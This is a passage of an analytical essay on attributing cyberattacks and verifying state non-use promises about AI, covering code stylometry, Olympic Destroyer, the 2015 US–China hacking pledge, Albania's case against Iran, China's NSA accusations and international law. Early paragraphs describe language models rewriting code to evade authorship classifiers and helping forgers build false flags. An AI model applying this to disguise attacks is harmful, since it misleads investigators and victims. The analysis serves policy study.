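Choi and colleagues tested whether language models could identify a program's author from much less material, giving them one known sample from each candidate. There were too many samples to compare at once, so the researchers ran a tournament over several rounds. The models identified the right author 65 per cent of the time among 500 C++ programmers, where a random guess would be right 0.2 per cent of the time, and 68.7 per cent of the time among 686 Java programmers. They were also fairly robust to deliberate attempts to make code look like someone else's work, and more so when the researchers warned them about such attempts.

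Language models can also help people hide where code came from. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) trained a classifier that identified, with 95 per cent accuracy, which project a piece of Java code came from. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten samples in sixteen ways each, for example by translating them into C++ and back. About a quarter of the 160 rewrites fooled the classifier. But only 46 of the 80 rewrites that the researchers could test ran correctly, and only eight of those 46 also fooled the classifier.

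Those models are several years old, and current ones would surely break the code less often. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) cites earlier work in which models rewrote programs to look less like the originals but behave the same. The style may still be recognisable after such a rewrite, as it was in most of the working rewrites in Pordanesh and Tan's test. But an attacker can easily make hundreds of versions and keep the ones that evade publicly available classifiers, though the investigators' own classifier might still detect them.

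None of this settles how well the methods would work on a real attack. Pordanesh and Tan did ask the models to imitate particular styles, but they measured whether the classifier missed the true source, not whether it blamed the person imitated. A false flag needs the second result. Choi and colleagues' candidates were all people with public code to compare, whereas a military programmer may have none, and several people may write one attack program using borrowed parts. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) lists malware attribution, and attribution that survives deliberate disguise, among the tasks to which this research still has to extend. (Work such as *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) tries to identify the AI model that wrote a program, which is a separate problem.)

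For now, a match in style is a reason to investigate someone and poor grounds for accusing a state.

### Why a whole campaign is harder to forge

Faking everything about an operation is much harder than faking one trace. The Olympic attackers copied an obscure header exactly but got Lazarus's habits wrong. Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored the passwords in the program. Olympic Destroyer used "123" and carried the password with it, because a worm that spreads by itself has to. The attackers also reused infrastructure across operations, which let Matonis link them to the election hackers. A later report on Securelist attributed Kaspersky's success to the attackers' "serious mistakes".

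To frame Lazarus convincingly, the attackers would have needed to imitate its working methods for months, work through servers North Korea had used before, and choose a target North Korea wanted to hit. Each of these steps costs money and adds another chance of an inconsistency. A forger also has to guess which details investigators will check, because they can check any of them.

This reply is mostly right about Olympic Destroyer but less reassuring about the future. Known false flags, like known sabotage programs, are a biased sample, and they probably make forgery look harder than it is. AI could also help a forger avoid some of the mistakes made in Pyeongchang. A model could check a false header against the code beneath it, or compare every password with the imitated group's past practice. It would be less able to supply servers with the right history, or to stop an informant inside the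 forger's own intelligence service from talking.

Someone framing an assuring state would find it easier to suggest a motive. The Olympic attackers had to cast suspicion on a country whose leader's sister was in the stadium. A state that has the world's most powerful AI, and has promised to limit how it uses that AI, would be a plausible suspect in almost any sophisticated attack on the restraining state.

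## The 2015 US–China promise on commercial hacking: how compliance was judged

In September 2015 the United States and China each promised not to steal business secrets by hacking in order to help their own companies. This is probably the closest precedent for a non-use assurance, because the promises covered a kind of secret computer operation and neither state accepted inspection. Like the victims of Stuxnet and Olympic Destroyer, American officials had to work out what had happened and who was responsible, but they also had to decide whether China's promise covered what they had found.

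### What the two presidents promised

Presidents Obama and Xi announced the promise on 25 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

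The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about hostile computer activity, and to help investigate cybercrime coming from their territory, as far as their own laws allowed. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side answered requests, with a hotline for disputes. Their job did not include judging whether either side was still stealing secrets. Neither government gained any right to examine the other's computers or question its hackers.

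In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that the question now was whether actions would follow words, and that his government would be watching. He also said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and said he could not guarantee every American's behaviour either. He asked only that China not sponsor such theft, and that it help enforce the law when it learned of private offenders. Xi's reservation was reasonable, but together with the words "knowingly support" it allowed China to answer almost any later accusation by saying that the hackers had acted on their own.

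### Why a breach depended on purpose

The promise did not prohibit most espionage. Suppose Chinese hackers stole the design of an American aircraft engine. China would have broken the promise if the theft was meant to help a Chinese manufacturer sell a cheaper copy, but not if it was meant to help the Chinese air force prepare for a war. The intrusion and the stolen files could be identical in both cases.

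After establishing the other elements of a breach, an accuser still had to prove that the theft had a commercial purpose, just as an accuser under a promise not to use AI must still prove that a covered AI system was used. Traces in the victim's network rarely settle either question. To prove a commercial purpose, investigators would have to find the order for the theft or follow the stolen data, perhaps to a company that soon released a suspiciously similar product.

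*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, concedes that thefts of navigation technology, which has military and commercial uses, are hard to classify without seeing what the thieves do with the data. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the promise might not cover attacks on defence contractors or makers of dual-use technology. These companies are among the most likely targets.

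A ban on all theft from private companies would have been easier to apply. Xi described something similar at the news conference when he said that neither government would support online theft of intellectual property, without mentioning a commercial purpose. But the United States wanted to distinguish commercial theft from hacking for national security, which it regarded as something all states do. China had called this distinction hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying in 2013, but then accepted it.

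Prosecutors did allege a commercial purpose in November 2017. Segal and Laskai report that three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, were charged with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for "commercial advantage and private financial gain". People working for themselves could have the same motive, so this charge alone would not show that the Chinese government had broken its promise.

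### Counting intrusions

Because it was so hard to establish the purpose of each intrusion, observers mostly judged compliance by counting intrusions. The main study was *Redline Drawn*, which came out nine months after the promise. For it, FireEye reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. It counted a compromise whenever a group got into a victim's network remotely. The data came from breaches FireEye had investigated, networks it monitored for customers, and its security products. Weedon (2015), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said the company had 3,100 customers in 67 countries.

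FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 of them on American networks. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures must count each intrusion in every month it was active, because otherwise four months at the April 2014 level would exceed the total of 262.

The number of active groups fell too. A FireEye analyst told FCW that the company had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, whereas 13 broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between the promise and June 2016. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second leaves out groups active only in other regions.

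On the day FireEye published its findings, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before China made the promise. According to Sanger's *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (2016), American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's view that the change was part of Xi's own effort.

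The figures for the last few months are probably too low. A study published in June 2016 could not include an intrusion that began in March and went unnoticed until the following year, so such counts tend to drop towards the end even when the rate of intrusions has not changed. Late detection cannot explain the whole decline, though, because by June 2016 investigators had had two years to find the intrusions of mid-2014.

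The intrusions that continued were not clear breaches either. FireEye described ten cases from the months around and after the promise, one of which involved four firms. In one case, a group collected data about navigation software at an American technology company and compressed it, apparently to take it away. In another, intruders at a European consulting firm prepared to take files about technology used in American military projects. Others stole passwords or installed backdoors, hidden ways of getting back into a network. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network after the promise in any of the ten cases. This is only weak evidence of innocence, since people who install a backdoor at a semiconductor company presumably intend to use it, but the intrusions alone do not prove theft.

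FireEye was also unsure how far the Chinese state controlled the groups. Some were government or military units, while others were contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals, and it was often hard to tell whether the government had directed an intrusion. So a count of "Chinese" intrusions included some by people Xi had said he could not answer for.

### Why the numbers fell

The September 2015 promise cannot have started a decline that began in mid-2014, though it may have deepened or prolonged it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit. China may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment during the summit, but the numbers were already falling by then.

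The American indictment of five Chinese military officers, announced in May 2014, fits the start of the decline much better. The timing is suggestive, but it is only one coincidence, and security companies had been publicly exposing Chinese hacking since early 2013. Obama did not authorise sanctions for hacking until April 2015, so the threat of sanctions may better explain why China made the promise than why the decline began. Segal and Laskai recount that when news reports that summer suggested Washington was ready to punish state-owned companies and senior officials, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

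Other causes lay inside China. Xi was cracking down on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends, which might have included hacking for private clients. He was also reorganising the armed forces. The new Strategic Support Force, which brought the army's hacking units under central control, was created on 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the decline began, although preparations for it may have disrupted the units earlier. FireEye credited a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and called the agreement one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years.

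There is also the possibility that the hackers simply became harder to catch. The number of intrusions that investigators observe is

O = N × d,

where N is the number that actually take place and d is the share that investigators discover. Suppose O falls from 60 a month to 6. If investigators always discover half of the intrusions, N has fallen from 120 to 12, and the promise looks like a success. If N has stayed at 120, then d has fallen from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, and the hackers have only become stealthier. Or N might have halved while d fell to 10 per cent. The counts are the same in all three cases.

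Segal and Laskai take the stealth explanation seriously. In one of the two accounts they offer, Beijing had already planned to move commercial spying from the army's hackers, who were relatively easy to detect, to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. The move caused a temporary lull, for which Beijing then took diplomatic credit.

The best evidence that the fall was at least partly real is a statement by Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), who was accusing China of violating the agreement at the time. In November 2018 he said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking deal* (2018). The NSA can spy on foreign hackers directly, so it does not depend on victims noticing them, and Joyce had no obvious reason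 to overstate China's compliance. Hacking probably did fall, but by less than the 90 per cent drop in FireEye's counts.

This way of judging compliance suits a promise to stop doing something frequent, but would work much less well for a non-use assurance. Before 2015 there were dozens of Chinese intrusions a month to compare with later ones, whereas a restraining state might have no earlier AI attacks to count. Suppose that an assuring state ignored its promise and carried out one operation every two years on average, at random times, and that the restraining state discovered half of them. The restraining state would then make one discovery every four years on average, so the chance of a year with no discoveries would be e^(−1/4), or about 78 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the assuring state kept its promise. A year without discoveries is therefore only slight evidence of compliance,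 and it would take many such years to build much confidence.

Partial compliance may also be less useful with a promise not to use AI against another state than it was with the 2015 promise. American companies were better off if China stole a tenth as many secrets, but a restraining state might not survive even if only one in ten AI operations against it went ahead.

### How Washington came to allege a breach

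The first official finding came in March 2018, two and a half years after the promise. The Office of the US Trade Representative had investigated China under Section 301, an American law against unfair foreign trade practices, and concluded that China had violated the agreement, according to Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. A presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) ordered action on tariffs in response to the investigation. According to the memorandum, China carried out and supported intrusions into American companies' networks, which served its economic development, scientific progress and military modernisation. Theft for military modernisation might well not have broken the promise.

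Other governments also had a reason to be cautious about the finding, because the office that made it was building a case for tariffs. The question was unsettled even within the American government. In July the State Department told Mitchell that it was still "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek further dialogue. According to FreightWaves' *USTR*, the Trade Representative's update that November was firmer and described the theft as more frequent and more sophisticated than in March.

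Joyce made his accusation in the same month, at an Aspen Institute conference. He said that China was by then "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that whether it had complied was "not black and white". MeriTalk's *Joyce* quotes him as unsure that anyone had flipped a switch, and C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) reports that he described behaviour that had eroded over the past year. A gradual return to hacking is awkward for the victim because no single intrusion marks the day the promise failed, and each new one is only a little worse than those the victim has already tolerated.

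On 20 December 2018 American prosecutors published an indictment of two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The Justice Department alleged that they belonged to the hacking group APT10, worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin, and acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau there. This was a much more specific claim about the state's role than FireEye's counts could support.

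It was less clear about the purpose of the hacking. The alleged hacking ran from 2006 to 2018, and much of it came before the promise. Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies* reports that the group's victims included companies, the Energy Department, NASA and the Navy, and that the group took the personal details of more than 100,000 personnel from the Navy. Stealing naval personnel records is ordinary espionage, which China had never promised to give up. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein linked the activity to a suspected violation of the 2015 commitment.

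Rosenstein also said that China's economic espionage had grown steadily since the agreement, Courthouse News reported. Six weeks earlier, Joyce had said that attacks were down dramatically. They may have been measuring different things. APT10 broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems, and used stolen passwords to reach the providers' clients. One such intrusion can do more damage than dozens of ordinary ones, so the number of intrusions could fall while the damage grew. Still, two senior US officials with access to secret evidence publicly disagreed about whether the problem was getting better or worse.

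China's Foreign Ministry called the 2018 allegations groundless and the prosecution a serious violation of the basic norms of international relations. Its spokesmen had responded similarly to earlier accusations. In 2013, when FireEye's investigators blamed an army unit for years of corporate theft, a spokesman called such claims irresponsible and unprofessional. The two men charged in 2018 remained at large, as did the officers indicted in 2014.

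The promise specified no penalty for a breach. Tariffs followed the Trade Representative's investigation, but hacking was only one of several complaints behind them, so nobody can say how much of the punishment was for breaking the promise. Segal and Laskai report that the Trump administration also demanded an end to state-sponsored hacking of companies before it would ease the trade war. Their second explanation for the renewed hacking is that American tariffs and investment restrictions may have caused it, by leaving China with little to gain from honouring the agreement. They point out that Chinese attacks on American networks fell in 2015 but rose in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, which suggests that the restraint depended on relations with Washington.

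### What a restraining state might lack

The United States had advantages in judging this promise that few restraining states would share. One was a large security industry working inside victims' networks. FireEye could measure a decline only because it had thousands of customers and years of records, and it acknowledged that how much it saw in a region depended on how many customers it had there. Such companies also choose what to publish, and mostly see the networks of clients who can pay. A restraining state could hire the same companies, but if they were based in the assuring state, it would be relying on them to expose their own government.

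Another advantage was signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic traffic. It let American officials check FireEye's conclusions against a separate source, and it probably informed Joyce's judgment that China was in breach. Without such a source, a restraining state would find it much harder to tell whether attacks had really declined or the attackers had become more skilled.

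The United States could also threaten sanctions that China had reason to fear. A week before Xi's visit, Obama said he was preparing measures to show Beijing that the hacking was more than "a matter of us being mildly upset". China sold a great deal to the United States and wanted the summit to go well. A smaller country could make the same threat to a state with the world's most powerful AI, but might not be able to carry it out without hurting itself more than the other state. It could instead threaten to resume its own AI development, but that threat would weaken each year as the AI gap between the two states grew.

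## Albania and China as accusers: whose evidence is believed

Albania had none of these advantages when hackers attacked its government's computers in July 2022, but within eight weeks it had blamed Iran, and the United States and Britain had publicly agreed. China has a large security industry and strong intelligence services, and since 2022 it has repeatedly accused the NSA of hacking Chinese institutions, but no other government appears to have endorsed its accusations. Better evidence explains part of Albania's success, and its alliances with powerful states explain much of the rest.

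### Albania's case against Iran

On 15 July 2022 the attackers began encrypting files on government computers, and when staff responded, the attackers released a second program that wiped disks. The attack disrupted the services Albanians used to pay utility bills, book medical appointments and enrol their children at school, according to the UK government's *UK condemns Iran for reckless cyber attack against Albania* (2022).

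This was clearly an attack and not a fault, because the attackers left a political message on the screens and claimed responsibility three days later under the name HomeLand Justice. They posed as taxpayers who objected to Albania sheltering the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group with a large camp near the port of Durrës.

The break-in went unnoticed until the attack. It took place about 14 months earlier, according to *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), by the FBI and the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Microsoft (2022), which led an investigation at the Albanian government's request, found that the intruders had probably got in through an unpatched Microsoft server in May 2021 and then copied email for months. Albania might still not know about them if they had done nothing more.

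Microsoft had several reasons to blame Iran. The disk-wiping program contained the same licence key as ZeroCleare, which Iranian state hackers had used against a Middle Eastern energy company in 2019. The encrypting program carried a digital certificate that Microsoft had seen on only 15 other files, some of them linked to Iran. One of the groups that stole the email had been stealing email since April 2020 in Israel, Saudi Arabia and four other countries of interest to Tehran. The attack also came a week before a planned MEK summit that Iran opposed.

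Microsoft thought a false flag unlikely because the attackers' messages closely copied those from earlier attacks on Iran. For example, they displayed Albanian leaders' phone numbers, much as earlier hackers had displayed a number for the Iranian Supreme Leader's office. This is a weak argument by itself, since the earlier messages were public and a forger could have copied them. A forger could also have taken the licence key from a copy of ZeroCleare. The email thefts are stronger evidence, because someone framing Iran would have had to keep up the disguise in seven countries for two years.

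Microsoft had high confidence that Iran's government had sponsored the attackers, but only moderate confidence that those who broke in first were linked to a group tied to Iran's intelligence ministry.

Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. The United States Institute of Peace notes that no country had ever cut ties over a cyberattack. Prime Minister Edi Rama called the evidence "irrefutable" and said that Albania had shared it with its NATO allies, but his statement included none of it. Microsoft published its findings the next day. Two weeks later, the FBI and CISA published digital fingerprints of the attackers' files, which defenders elsewhere could search for.

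Albania's allies differed in whether and how firmly they blamed Iran for the cyberattack. The United States said in the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran’s Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) that its own officials had worked in Albania for weeks and had concluded that Iran's government conducted the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that "Iranian state-linked cyber actors" were almost certainly responsible. NATO's members, in a joint statement, merely acknowledged that Albania and other allies had blamed Iran. The European Union condemned the attack without mentioning Iran.

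On 9 September the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. The ministry was already under American sanctions for supporting terrorism and abusing human rights, so the new ones probably changed little in practice. Iran denied the accusation. At about the same time, hackers attacked the Albanian police, and Rama's government blamed "the same aggressors". Albania had persuaded its most important allies, but the accusation did not stop the attacks.

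### What China has published about the NSA

China's first detailed case concerned Northwestern Polytechnical University, which specialises in aerospace and defence research. The university reported phishing emails in June 2022, and in September the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of breaking in. A year later the centre said it had identified the attackers, according to SecurityWeek.

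Lina Lau, an investigator based in Australia, collected the published evidence in inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025). Chinese investigators found that 98 per cent of the activity fell between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the American east coast. None took place at weekends, at Christmas, or on the American holidays of Memorial Day and Independence Day. An operator once forgot to change a setting, and the resulting error message revealed the name of a directory that the investigators associated with the NSA. Of the 41 tools they recovered, 16 matched tools in the Shadow Brokers' leak from the NSA, and another 23 were about 97 per cent similar to leaked ones.

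Western companies often use this sort of evidence, and it's suggestive. But by 2022 anyone could download the leaked tools, and an impostor can work American office hours. Tools found before the leak would be much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone outside the NSA could have had them. The Chinese investigators said they had found some in earlier break-ins at the university, but gave no details. They also blanked out part of every server address they listed, so outsiders could not check them against their own records. Lau notes that no independent source has verified the allegations.

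SentinelOne's *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024) is more critical of China's accusations in general. According to the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *China Targets US Hacking Ops in Media Offensive*, it argues that China mostly recycled leaked American documents until 2023, and from the middle of that year made accusations through state media with no technical support. That seems slightly unfair to the university case, in which the investigators described new findings but released little that anyone else could test.

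The next accusation was weaker. After the Asian Winter Games in Harbin in February 2025, the same centre counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' computer systems. The count is weak evidence because it probably includes the automated probes that any public server receives. In April the Harbin police put three people they described as NSA agents on a wanted list, and state media said that the University of California and Virginia Tech had taken part, without explaining how. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Chinese security company 360 says it helped trace the attacks to an NSA hacking unit. The police named suspects, as an American indictment would, but gave much less detail about what each person had done than American prosecutors gave about the Russian officers behind Olympic Destroyer.

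China published its fullest evidence on 19 October 2025, when it accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center. The centre keeps China's standard time, and the country's banks, power grids and armed forces depend on it. The Ministry of State Security said it had evidence but gave none in its announcement, Fortune (2025) reported. Later that day, CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, released a technical account, which appears in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* ("Ironclad evidence!...").

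CNCERT describes an intrusion that began in 2022, when attackers broke into more than ten employees' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. They got the password to an office computer from a network administrator's phone and logged in to the computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023. They then installed a series of spying tools, stole data from an internal server, and tried to attack the system that distributes high-precision time.

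The main link to the NSA was the attackers' data-stealing program, which CNCERT found very similar to DanderSpritz, a toolkit in the Shadow Brokers' leak of April 2017. Some of the program's modules had build dates as early as 2016, before the leak. If those dates are genuine, the modules came from the NSA or from someone who had already stolen its tools, but a programmer can fake a build date. CNCERT also noted that many logins were before dawn in Beijing, which is daytime in the United States. The two data thefts that it dates to the hour fit this pattern less well, because they happened at 9 a.m. in Beijing, or 9 p.m. in Washington.

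This account answers some of SentinelOne's criticism, since CNCERT gave a timeline and published addresses for some of the control servers. It also relied on an operation that others had already studied. In June 2023, Kaspersky exposed the phone attacks, which it called Operation Triangulation, after finding them on its own employees' iPhones. It did not say who was responsible, but Russia's Federal Security Service blamed the NSA the same day. This seems to be the closest any other government has come to supporting China's case.

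The United States has said almost nothing about China's accusations. The US Embassy did not directly address the time-centre allegations, according to Rescana's *China Accuses US NSA of Cyberattacks Targeting National Time Service Center (2022-2024)* (2025). In Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), a Chinese spokesman complained that the United States had not responded to any of these cases. This silence is poor evidence of guilt, because an intelligence agency that denied only the false accusations would seem to admit the rest.

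The spokesman, Lin Jian, was himself answering an accusation. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department described two hacking platforms run by a Chinese company whose clients, it said, included China's military and civilian intelligence agency. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) reports the department's original claim that prominent organisations had been breached. Two days later the department revised its statement to call them targets, according to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026). The correction is to the department's credit, but it also shows that an experienced accuser can be wrong about whether a break-in happened, which is the first thing it has to prove.

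Feng's article, published in the state-run *Global Times* the day after the American announcement, added new Chinese claims. An unnamed expert described two groups that supposedly operate from the United States. One, NightEagle, stole email from a single organisation for nearly a year, and the other got into government offices through their contractors. The article offered no evidence that either group was American.

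### Why nobody joined China

Other governments may have stayed silent for reasons other than weak evidence. After Snowden's revelations, few of them probably need convincing that the NSA spies on China. They may believe the accusation but see no reason to condemn something they do themselves. Iran's hackers had disrupted public services in Albania, which is much easier to condemn than copying files. China says that the NSA was also preparing for sabotage at the time centre, but such preparation is hard to distinguish from spying until the sabotage starts.

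Supporting Albania also carried little diplomatic risk for the United States and Britain, which were allied with Albania and already on bad terms with Iran. A government that endorsed China's accusations would have offended the United States and gained little. Albania had both better evidence and better allies than China, so the two cases can't show how much the evidence mattered.

A restraining state should probably expect to be treated more like China than like Albania. It would be accusing one of the world's most powerful states, and a breach might well look like ordinary espionage. Other governments might privately believe the accusation and still say nothing.

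### When a state answers for its hackers

International law makes a state responsible for the acts of its own organs, including soldiers and intelligence officers who exceed their orders. The test is stricter for private people. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of private people who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control.

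The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, decided how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The court held that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control", but in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) the court kept its own test, under which an accuser must show that the state controlled, or gave instructions for, the particular operation.

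Calling an attack "state-sponsored", the usual phrase in cyber attribution, does not prove much under this test, since US sponsorship of the contras did not meet it. Britain described Iran's hackers as a fluid network of groups with differing ties to the state, probably including contractors. If contractors carried out the attack on Albania, Albania would have to prove that Iranian officials ordered or ran that attack, not just that Iran generally supported the contractors. In the hypothetical blackout, the payment record passes the test because it describes the job, whereas a record of a monthly retainer for unspecified services would probably fail.

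### How much proof the court wants

The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof and requires stronger evidence for graver charges. In the Bosnian genocide case, it required evidence that was "fully conclusive". It appears never to have ruled on a state's responsibility for a computer attack, but it has decided two cases about naval mines, which can also cause damage long after whoever laid them has gone.

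In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain alleged, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice found in 1949 that Britain had not proved this with the certainty so serious a charge required. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched that coast closely enough that it must have known about the mines, and it had warned nobody. Direct evidence of what Albania knew was in territory only Albania controlled, so the court let Britain rely on inference, provided that this left "no room for reasonable doubt".

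That reasoning could help a restraining state. If the activity logs are on servers in the assuring state, a court might accept circumstantial evidence instead. It might also find that the assuring state knowingly let attackers use its territory, even if nobody could prove it had hired them. But the court's leniency has limits. In the Bosnian case, Serbia redacted parts of its defence council's records, and the court neither ordered it to produce the full text nor shifted the burden of proof.

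The other case, *Oil Platforms* (2003), is more discouraging. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1988 after a mine damaged one of its warships, and claimed self-defence. Other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq was also laying mines at the time. If matching serial numbers were not enough, a 97 per cent resemblance to tools that anyone can download would be unlikely to persuade the court.

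An accuser may not get a hearing, because the court can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If either has not, the restraining state has to judge the evidence itself, and if it retaliates and is wrong, it may have broken the law.

### Whether an accuser must show its evidence

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed in a UN report that accusations that a state committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They added that if an attack appears to come from a state's territory, that might not be enough to blame the state. The report is not a treaty and does not specify who must see the evidence or how much.

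Several Western governments have denied that they must publish their evidence. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that no law required a state to disclose the information behind an attribution, and the United States, the Netherlands, France and Germany took similar positions between 2016 and 2021. They can reconcile this with the 2015 report by showing the evidence in private, as Albania did with its allies. China and Russia have pressed accusers to produce more proof. China rejects American accusations as lacking evidence, but the ministry announced its own time-centre accusation without any. Western governments that claim a right to withhold evidence cannot easily object when China does the same.

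The UN's talks have not settled the disagreement. In July 2025 the working group holding the talks agreed to hand over to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, from 2026. The forum works by consensus, so an accused state can block any decision. Its mandate also includes no power to investigate an attack or rule on an accusation. An assuring state could therefore demand public proof of a breach, a restraining state could refuse to give it, and both could find some support in the UN's record.

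### Choosing a helper

Albania owed much of its success to outsiders. Microsoft and the FBI investigated the attack together, and the White House endorsed the conclusion. If Albania had been a restraining state and the United States the assuring state, Albania could hardly have trusted any of the three to establish a breach. It would have been letting the suspect into its networks, where the suspect could learn what the investigators knew and perhaps remove some of the evidence.

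The assuring state's private companies are more likely than its government to help a victim prove a breach. American companies helped to expose Stuxnet and fast16, which were probably American operations. But they were not working for the victims, and they did not have to announce that their own government had just broken a promise. A company that depends on government contracts might decline such a job, and its government might forbid it to publish.

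A rival of the assuring state would probably be glad to help, but its word would be worth less. How much a helper's accusation should change a neutral government's mind depends on the ratio

L = P(it accuses, if the suspect is guilty) ÷ P(it accuses, if the suspect is innocent).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival would accuse the assuring state 90 per cent of the time if it were guilty and 60 per cent if it were innocent. L is then 1.5, so the accusation is weak evidence of guilt. An ally of the assuring state might accuse it 20 per cent of the time if it were guilty and 1 per cent if it were innocent. The ally's accusation would multiply the odds of guilt by 20. But the restraining state would usually not get such an accusation, and neutral governments would learn very little from the ally's silence.

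The United States was Iran's rival in 2022, so on this reasoning a neutral government should not have given much weight to its word alone. The technical findings were stronger evidence because another laboratory could check many of them, as with Kaspersky's work on Olympic Destroyer.

A restraining state could use this to offset its helpers' biases. It could copy the affected disks before anyone repaired them and give identical copies to a company from the assuring state and another from a rival. If both found the same intruder, it would be hard to attribute the finding to either company's loyalties. But the state would have to let companies from two foreign powers examine its government's computers, which is a lot to ask of a state that has just been hacked. Scholars have proposed an independent international body for such work, but none exists. Even if both companies agreed about what was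 on the disks, they would still not know who ordered the intrusion.

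## The Pentagon's vaccine campaign in the Philippines: covert influence exposed years later

In 2020 and 2021 the US military used fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against Chinese vaccines, masks and test kits. The Philippines has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951, so the Pentagon was deceiving the population of an ally. Filipinos learned of the campaign from journalists in June 2024. Albania could give investigators its damaged disks, but an influence operation may never touch the target government's computers. In this case, most of the evidence was on social media companies' servers or in the memories of Americans who knew about the campaign.

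### How the campaign worked

The campaign began in spring 2020, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Chinese officials had suggested that an American brought the virus to Wuhan, and American commanders feared China was winning influence in Southeast Asia with its medical aid. Soldiers and contractors at an air base in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos online. A typical post, in Tagalog, said that the virus and vaccine both came from China and that nobody should trust China. By that summer the military was running a version for Central Asia and the Middle East, which played on a rumour that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin.

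At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign. They could not stop it because Defence Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order in 2019 that let commanders bypass diplomats in such operations against China or Russia.

A senior officer involved told Reuters that "we were looking at how we could drag China through the mud". The military misled Filipinos, but its intended victim was China. Similarly, if an assuring state used AI to mislead a restraining state's public about a rival's vaccines, it could say that it had acted against the rival and had kept its promise to the restraining state, and its officials might even believe this.

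### How reporters and platforms traced the accounts

Former military officials described the fake accounts to Reuters, which then found at least 300 matching accounts on X, formerly Twitter. Almost all dated from the summer of 2020 and used the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". After Reuters asked X about the accounts, X concluded from their activity and its internal data that they were a coordinated bot campaign, and removed them. X's conclusion supports the claim that one operator ran the accounts, but the evidence linking them to the military is mainly what the officials said.

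The technical evidence was better for the accounts aimed at Muslim countries. X had used internet addresses and browser data to identify more than 150 accounts that US Central Command and its contractors ran from Tampa, according to an internal X document that Reuters reviewed.

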